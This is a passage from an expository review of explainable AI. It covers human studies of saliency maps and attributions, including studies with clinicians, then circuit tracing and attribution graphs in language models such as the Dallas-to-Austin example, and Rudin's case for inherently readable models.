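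Nguyen and colleagues also estimated results for unaltered photographs in their usual proportions, and heatmaps look better in those estimates. For ImageNet, they compared people with a simple program that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence is high enough. The program was right 80.8% of the time, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the label and confidence and 88.8% for people who also saw the best heatmap. But people shown maps of prominent objects also beat the program by at least about six points, so part of the benefit probably came from directing attention to the object rather than from information about the classifier. For dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the program, and only people shown similar images did better.

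Experts also did worse with heatmaps than with similar images. Five machine learning researchers who used Grad-CAM were right 68% of the time, and six who used similar images were right 77% of the time, although eleven people are too few for a firm comparison. The pointing game and two related measures, which give a heatmap a higher score for covering the labelled object, were only weakly correlated with people's accuracy (−0.12 to 0.22).

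### Clinicians and biased models

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations would keep clinicians from being misled by a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to AI predictions with explanations and 231 to predictions without. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that the participants worked at hospitals in 13 US states and saw six AI predictions each.

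Some of the predictions came from systematically biased models. Miliard reported in *JAMA research* that the image explanations did not meaningfully reduce the harm from this bias, although they could in principle have exposed it by highlighting something irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed look more favourable. Of the 34 that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported a benefit. One of these 23 studies had 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans without help, then with an AI prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% when the map was added, but the last 0.8 points were not statistically significant. Most of the gain came from the prediction, so this study should not be counted as a success for explanations.

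Only one of the review's more reliable studies was a real-time trial. It took place in an emergency department, where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received predictions with Grad-CAM maps, even though the model was accurate. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. More detail made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy.

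Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found an improvement, both with methods designed to make users stop and think, such as presenting contrasting explanations. Two others found harm, and in one of them clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of the cases where it was deliberately wrong. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls this danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust bad advice.

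Most of this evidence is weak. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They conclude that attributions improve clinicians' opinion of a system more often than they improve clinicians' decisions.

### Where explanations helped

In some trials, people did better with explained predictions than with unexplained ones. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* tested 76 dermatologists and measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for patients with and without the disease. It was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found a larger effect in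 a factory inspection task, where explanations cut the median error rate to about a fifth of the rate with unexplained AI.

Explanations can also work well for text. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive writing, and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved their decisions. It also estimated that people who made full use of the information in the text could achieve accuracy roughly 10% above the AI prediction alone on this task, and 15% above it when judging whether reviews were positive.

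By contrast, *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* found little effect on the diagnosis of genetic conditions from photographs of faces. All participants first made a diagnosis unaided and then saw the AI's probabilities. One group also received saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, which is also when a clinician has least to learn from it.

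Pooled results suggest that AI support helps people mainly through its predictions rather than its explanations. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) combined experiments on classification tasks and found that people did better with explained AI support, but that the explanations were not the decisive cause. The type of explanation made little difference, but the studies' risk of bias affected the results. Haag's journal article, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), covers 4,589 participants and still describes a literature in which some studies report improvements and others report negligible or negative effects.

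People may also need practice with feedback, because a participant who never learns whether her answers were right cannot learn when to trust an explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) found ten studies that gave people this feedback during the main task. The studies covered 14 tasks, from predicting reoffending to screening baggage, and some used no explanations.

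None of these experiments asked people to name a change that would alter a decision, which is what a refused applicant needs to know. The nearest evidence in Ud Din and colleagues' review is a study that randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation or counterfactual images. Counterfactual images show how a picture would have to differ for the prediction to switch. They did significantly better than the other two methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction. These results do not show whether participants could have named such a change themselves, though showing people the change seems a natural way to teach them what would alter a decision.

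### Simplified models and supplied stories

An attribution leaves out most of what a network does, but this alone is not a reason to reject it. Scientists often understand things through idealisations, which are models they know are false in some respects. The ideal gas law explains why the pressure in a tyre rises on a hot day, even though it falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract each other. The philosopher Will Fleisher defended post-hoc explanations on these grounds in 2022. On this view, an explanation can give genuine understanding of a network even if it misdescribes how the network works.

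The comparison with the gas law suits LIME and other surrogates fairly well, because they make predictions that people can check. For example, the sum that approximates the loan function near the approved applicant is very accurate there, even though it falsely treats salary and payslips as separate. But an engineer also knows that the gas law fails when a gas is close to turning liquid. People who receive an attribution seldom learn where it stops being accurate, and without knowing that, they cannot use it in the same way.

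A Shapley attribution fits the comparison less well because, by itself, it predicts nothing about other inputs. The reader has to add a rule, most naturally that losing a variable lowers the score by that variable's attribution. The two banks give the approved applicant identical attributions, but this rule correctly predicts the effect of losing her salary only at the bank with the linear formula.

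Critics of attributions object that an attribution identifies the inputs that mattered but not how the model used them, so the reader fills in a plausible explanation. The experiments above fit this criticism. Someone who sees snow highlighted behind several animals classified as wolves can easily guess that the network calls any such animal on snow a wolf, which is roughly right for that network. A highlighted ear does not suggest any particular rule for telling two foxes apart. A highlighted dog suggests that the classifier recognized the breed, which was false for the altered photographs.

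Every explanation, including the gas law, relies on the reader to fill gaps. But the gas law specifies how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so competent readers will predict the same pressure. People reading a heatmap can infer incompatible rules, and they can't tell from the map which is right. It therefore seems better to treat an attribution as a source of hypotheses. The guess about snow is easy to test by pasting a snowy background behind a husky that the network had classified correctly. If the label changes, the person has stronger evidence than the map gave that snow affects the network's classification.

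### When the rule is clear but makes no sense

A person who can predict a model's decisions perfectly may still feel that she does not understand it. Selbst and Barocas distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is *inscrutable* when its rules are too numerous, complex and interdependent for anyone to follow. It is *nonintuitive* when people can follow the rules but cannot see why they should hold.

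Inscrutability depends on the model's mathematics. Selbst and Barocas name four properties that make a model easier to work through mentally: a constant rate of change, effects that always go in one direction, no sudden jumps, and few variables. Attributions, surrogates and simpler models are attempts to deal with inscrutability.

No attribution method makes a rule intuitive. Selbst and Barocas quote the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who imagines marketers using the fruit people eat for breakfast to choose which shoes to advertise to them. A model that did this could be linear, with one weight per fruit. Its attributions would be exact and anyone could predict its output, but nobody could say why people who eat bananas should be shown ads for boots.

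The difference matters because people who ask for explanations usually want to judge whether a decision was justified. Selbst and Barocas argue that these people rely on intuition to judge a rule once it has been described to them. Intuition is enough to reject a rule that identifies wolves by the snow behind them, but not to judge one that is strange but not obviously wrong. Such rules are to be expected, since people use machine learning largely to find true patterns that no person would have thought of. Selbst and Barocas add that requiring causal rules would not remove the strangeness, because the real causes of human behaviour can be just as complicated and surprising.

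A strange rule can still need an explanation even if it predicts well on new cases. The newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting" did well on its test messages, but no one could tell from that accuracy that the rule would fail elsewhere.

Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend looking beyond the model to how it was developed, and want developers to document their choices, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The pneumonia model from the first section shows why this can be necessary. Its rule that asthma lowers the risk of death is short enough for anyone to apply, and an attribution would show it correctly. But the rule arose from how hospitals treated patients with asthma, which neither the model nor its inputs recorded.

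## Does tracing internal computation or fitting a readable model do better?

An attribution shows which inputs mattered, but readers have to guess how the model used them. Researchers can reduce the guesswork by tracing the steps a network takes to compute its score, or by instead fitting a model that people can read.

The loan function shows what a trace could add. Suppose the bank's network handles yes-or-no applications with a single ReLU unit,

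c = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1),

and outputs c + x3. The unit is on only for applicants with both a salary and payslips, so we might label it "confirmed salary". For the approved applicant at (1, 1, 1), a trace would show one point from confirmed salary and one from savings. It would also show that the unit's input is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A reader could work out that losing the salary would turn the unit off and lower the score to 1, below the threshold of 1.25. The second bank, which uses 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3, has no such unit. Its trace would look different, although both banks give her the attributions (0.5, 0.5, 1).

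### Finding parts that can be labelled

The units of a real network are rarely so easy to label. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between token positions, and its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. A single neuron in an MLP often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

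A sparse autoencoder is a separate network meant to undo this. It rewrites the activity at one point of the model as a combination of patterns from a learned dictionary. Its training penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and the use of many patterns at once. Each pattern is an internal feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

A sparse autoencoder describes what the network represents at one point, but not how it computes the next step. A transcoder learns to imitate that step. It takes the input of an MLP and predicts the output, using internal features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer version. Each internal feature reads the model's activity x at one layer, through

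a = JumpReLU(W·x),

where JumpReLU passes on a number above a learned threshold and outputs 0 otherwise. The feature can then contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one.

The researchers, who work at the AI company Anthropic, trained such transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million internal features, with an average of 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of about 21.7%.

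When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the small model's MLPs with the largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50% of cases. The match is probably better on ordinary text, because the test excluded tokens that the original model predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Still, a replacement that gives a different answer half the time cannot substitute for the original.

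### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction, and add these differences back as *error nodes*, which remain unexplained. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others, and the factors that rescale activity between layers. The corrected replacement gives exactly the original's output by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two compute the output in the same way.

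The next step is to compute the direct effects. With everything else frozen, one internal feature s affects the input of a later one t linearly:

effect of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t).

The effects on t add up to its input before the threshold. Each effect is a weight times a value, as in the linear bank in the first section, but here the calculation is applied at every step inside the network. The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the errors and the possible outputs.

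Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the graph needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of each effect and scale the effects on each node to sum to 1. They then multiply the scaled effects along each path to the output and add up the results. For example, if feature A supplies half of the input to an output, and B supplies 40% of the input to A, then B's influence on the output through A is 0.2. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence on the output, then the connections that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 connections.

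The table shows how different settings changed the graph for one prompt, in which the model completed an acronym. The last column is the share of the important nodes' inputs that the remaining graph accounts for.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, researchers label the remaining internal features and group those that play similar roles. They then test the resulting explanation by suppressing or activating these groups in the original model.

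### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized a link between the two cities.

The graph contained both a route through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. In the route through Texas, internal features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that promote saying the name of a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activated features that promote the word "Austin".

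Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of internal features to negative multiples of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas group reduced the activity of the Texas group but hardly affected the group for saying a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the group for saying a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

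They also ran a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the internal features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and only the internal representation of the state had changed. An attribution to the words of the prompt could show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered, but it could not show the role of Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention.

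Some of the other tests are weaker than they look. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing a feature is almost certain to have the direct effects shown in the graph, because the test uses the same weights and frozen attention patterns as the graph. Only the later effects, including those on the output, are a real test of the graph. The researchers also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which may put the network in a state that no ordinary text produces, just as an off-data input is unlike any real input.

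Other research teams have found the same intermediate step in different models. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report it for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, again alongside a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found it in Llama 3.1 8B without a transcoder. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed the same six groups as in Haiku. Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six.

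The models and methods agree, so the Texas step is probably not an artifact of one dictionary. However, Arora and colleagues knew the published result when they selected fewer than a tenth of the neurons by hand, so the match between the groups is less striking than the effects on the answers.

### How often a graph helps

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas prompt was one of the successes. When the method worked, a trained researcher usually understood the overall picture within one or two hours, not counting further tests. The figure of a quarter may be too high, because the researchers were judging their own understanding of the graphs.

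Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one internal feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off. When they disturbed the original model and its corrected replacement in the same way, the two responded similarly one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more reliable for nearby steps than for a long chain of them.

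The graph sometimes misses the part that matters. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it showed that Haiku answered "B" because of an internal feature marking B as the correct option. It did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention, which the method freezes. When a user used scrambled capital letters to ask for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

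The tools have since become easier to use. Anthropic released them publicly in May 2025, though *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* says that the graphs only "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the method on language models with up to 14 billion weights. It limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential internal features, and each graph took at most a minute or two to compute. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a model that also reads images, but human experts still had to work out the final explanation from each graph.

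*DifFRACT* (2026) traces the computation inside image-generating models and represents it as a graph. On three such models, the median rank correlation between the graph's ranking of nodes and the effects of switching off single nodes was between 0.57 and 0.69. The ranking is therefore informative, but it would often be wrong about which of two nodes mattered more. Producing a graph took 23 minutes on average for one of the models and 46 for another.

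Lindsey and colleagues warn against treating the method as a safety audit because it would quite likely miss an important computation. A trace can show that a particular mechanism exists, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### The same problems inside the network

Tracing brings back several problems of input attribution, including the choice of variables. An input already consists of pixels or words, but researchers have to choose the internal features, and different dictionaries give different ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because the dictionary had split "say during" into many narrower features. Larger dictionaries split concepts further, while smaller ones capture less of the computation.

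A dictionary can also hide a simpler description. Graphs for addition show features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite evidence that models instead represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. Transcoders can "shatter" such a shape into separate pieces, because they are trained to produce accurate outputs but not to preserve geometry. A transcoder's outputs can therefore be right even if the graph misdescribes the model's method. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

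Researchers disagree about whether dictionaries are needed. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoders did substantially better than neurons. Arora and colleagues object that these tests kept the most active neurons rather than those with the largest attributions. They compared neurons with sparse autoencoders on prompts such as "The parents", where the model should prefer "are" to "is". Keeping about 200 neurons and setting the rest to their average activity left the model's preference almost intact, and sparse autoencoders needed about as many internal features.

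Another advantage of neurons is that they are part of the original model, so using them adds no error nodes. But the test sentences were short and followed fixed templates, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete set of neurons is still too large for a person to interpret easily. Their result shows that dictionaries should have to beat neurons in a fair test, but it does not establish that neurons are easier to understand.

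Interactions are also a problem when tracing internal computation. Attention multiplies the information at a position by a weight that depends on other parts of the text. Freezing the weight gives all the credit to the information. If payslips were the attention weight in x1·x2, salary would get the whole point and payslips none. Arora and colleagues also freeze attention, but for products inside the MLPs they halve the gradient, which would give salary and payslips 0.5 each. The Shapley value gives the same equal split, which hides the interaction.

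Researchers are working on tracing attention. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)* describes graphs for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, that include readable components for attention and show which pairs of internal features direct it. Thousands of features are active in a prompt, so there are millions of possible pairs.

Another familiar problem concerns variables that are zero. The refused applicant at (0, 0, 1) got no attribution for her missing salary and payslips when the baseline was also zero. Attribution graphs likewise include only active internal features, although the absence of one can decide the answer. Suppose a third bank computes

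x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2) + x3.

This gives the same score as the original formula for all eight yes-or-no applications. Its unit represents an "unconfirmed salary" and subtracts the salary's point when there are no payslips. The unit is off for the approved applicant, so it drops out of the graph. The graph then shows one point from salary, one from savings and none from payslips, even though the bank would refuse her without payslips.

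In Haiku, internal features for "can't answer" are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The second prompt serves as a baseline, and the researcher has to think of a suitable one.

The third bank also shows why tracing should not satisfy implementation invariance, the axiom that networks computing the same function must get the same attributions. Two networks can reach the same score by different steps, and a trace should distinguish them. This makes traces more informative about a network's workings, but it also means that nobody can check them from the scores alone.

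Pruning carries the risk described in the million-variable example, since many small effects can add up to a large one. When effects are measured by absolute size, two strong effects that cancel both count as influential, even if together they do nothing. Ameisen and colleagues count pruned nodes as errors when they report how much a graph explains, while most lists of top variables don't account for what they omit. In the acronym example, the default graph of 55 nodes left 30% of the important inputs unaccounted for.

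### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, people should use models they can understand directly instead of explaining black-box models. An explanation that always agreed with the model would make the model unnecessary. One that agrees in 90% of cases is wrong for one person in ten, and that person usually can't tell.

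Rudin rejected the common objection that readable models are less accurate, for tabular data whose variables already mean something, such as age or income. In one of her examples, using data from Broward County in Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. The list predicted a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. However, both methods were wrong for roughly a third of people. A complex model has little chance to do better when the outcome is so hard to predict from the data, so this example is weak evidence about tasks where the outcome is more predictable.

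Rudin also argued that when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple, and therefore readable. This variety helps someone choosing a model, but Caraker and colleagues found that it also makes rankings of variables unstable.

### Curves and a few pairs

A less restrictive kind of readable model is an additive model with a few interactions,

score = b + f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) + a few terms of the form fij(xi, xj).

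Each one-variable function can be drawn as a curve, and each two-variable function as a map. A reader can work out the score by looking up one value on each graph and adding the values. The loan function fits this form exactly, with a map for salary and payslips and a straight line for savings.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) used such a model to predict deaths from pneumonia. Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the patient who died 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.6% for a random forest. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, the misleading pattern described in the first section. Doctors could see this effect in the model's asthma term and change or remove it. With a post-hoc method, someone would have had to choose the right patients to explain and then notice the pattern.

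Later comparisons support Rudin's claim about tables. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model and seven common alternatives on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. A readable model may still be less accurate on a particular table, but anyone who wants to use an unreadable one should have to justify that choice.

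Additive models have their own ambiguities. The product x1·x2 is equal to

0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.25 + (x1 − 0.5)·(x2 − 0.5).

One version shows only a pair, while the other also shows separate effects of salary and payslips. Software needs a convention for choosing between them, as an interaction index does. Here the choice affects only how the reader sees the model, because all the terms are available and anyone can add them up to get the exact score for any applicant.

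A model's readability also depends on its size. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 possible pairs, and a model that used even 200 of those pairs would be hard to remember all at once. If salary and payslips always match, the curves show which one the bank's model uses, but not whether that choice is justified.

### Images and language

Rudin's argument is much weaker for photographs and text. The brightness of one pixel has no fixed meaning, because a wolf can appear anywhere in the picture. An additive model of pixels would give each position its own curve, so it could not recognize the same ear in two places. An accurate model has to construct intermediate variables, such as edges and ears, and people find these variables hard to read.

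Some image classifiers make only the last step readable. Rudin pointed to networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. A person can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted, but not how the deep network computed the similarity. Sum-of-Parts, the model that adds up scores for groups of patches, has the same limitation.

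One approach for language models is to train the network to have fewer connections to follow. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a language model's weights to be zero. They then removed every part not needed for a simple task, such as ending quoted text in a program with the right quotation mark. What remained was often small enough to follow, and many of its units corresponded to recognizable concepts. This approach uses no separate dictionary, so it has no reconstruction error, but someone still has to find the relevant part of the network for each task.

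At a given size, a network with fewer non-zero weights was easier to follow but less capable. Larger networks improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Llama 3.1 8B, by comparison, has about 8 billion weights. To explain their own results, Arora and colleagues suggest that newer designs may already be making ordinary networks sparser, for example by sending each input through only some of the MLPs, but they did not test this.

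A bank can fit a readable model alongside its network and compare their accuracy on the same held-back applications. If the difference is negligible, tracing the network would take a lot of work and only partly explain a model the bank does not need. The developer of a large language model has no readable alternative of similar ability, so a tracing method that works for a quarter of prompts can still be useful.
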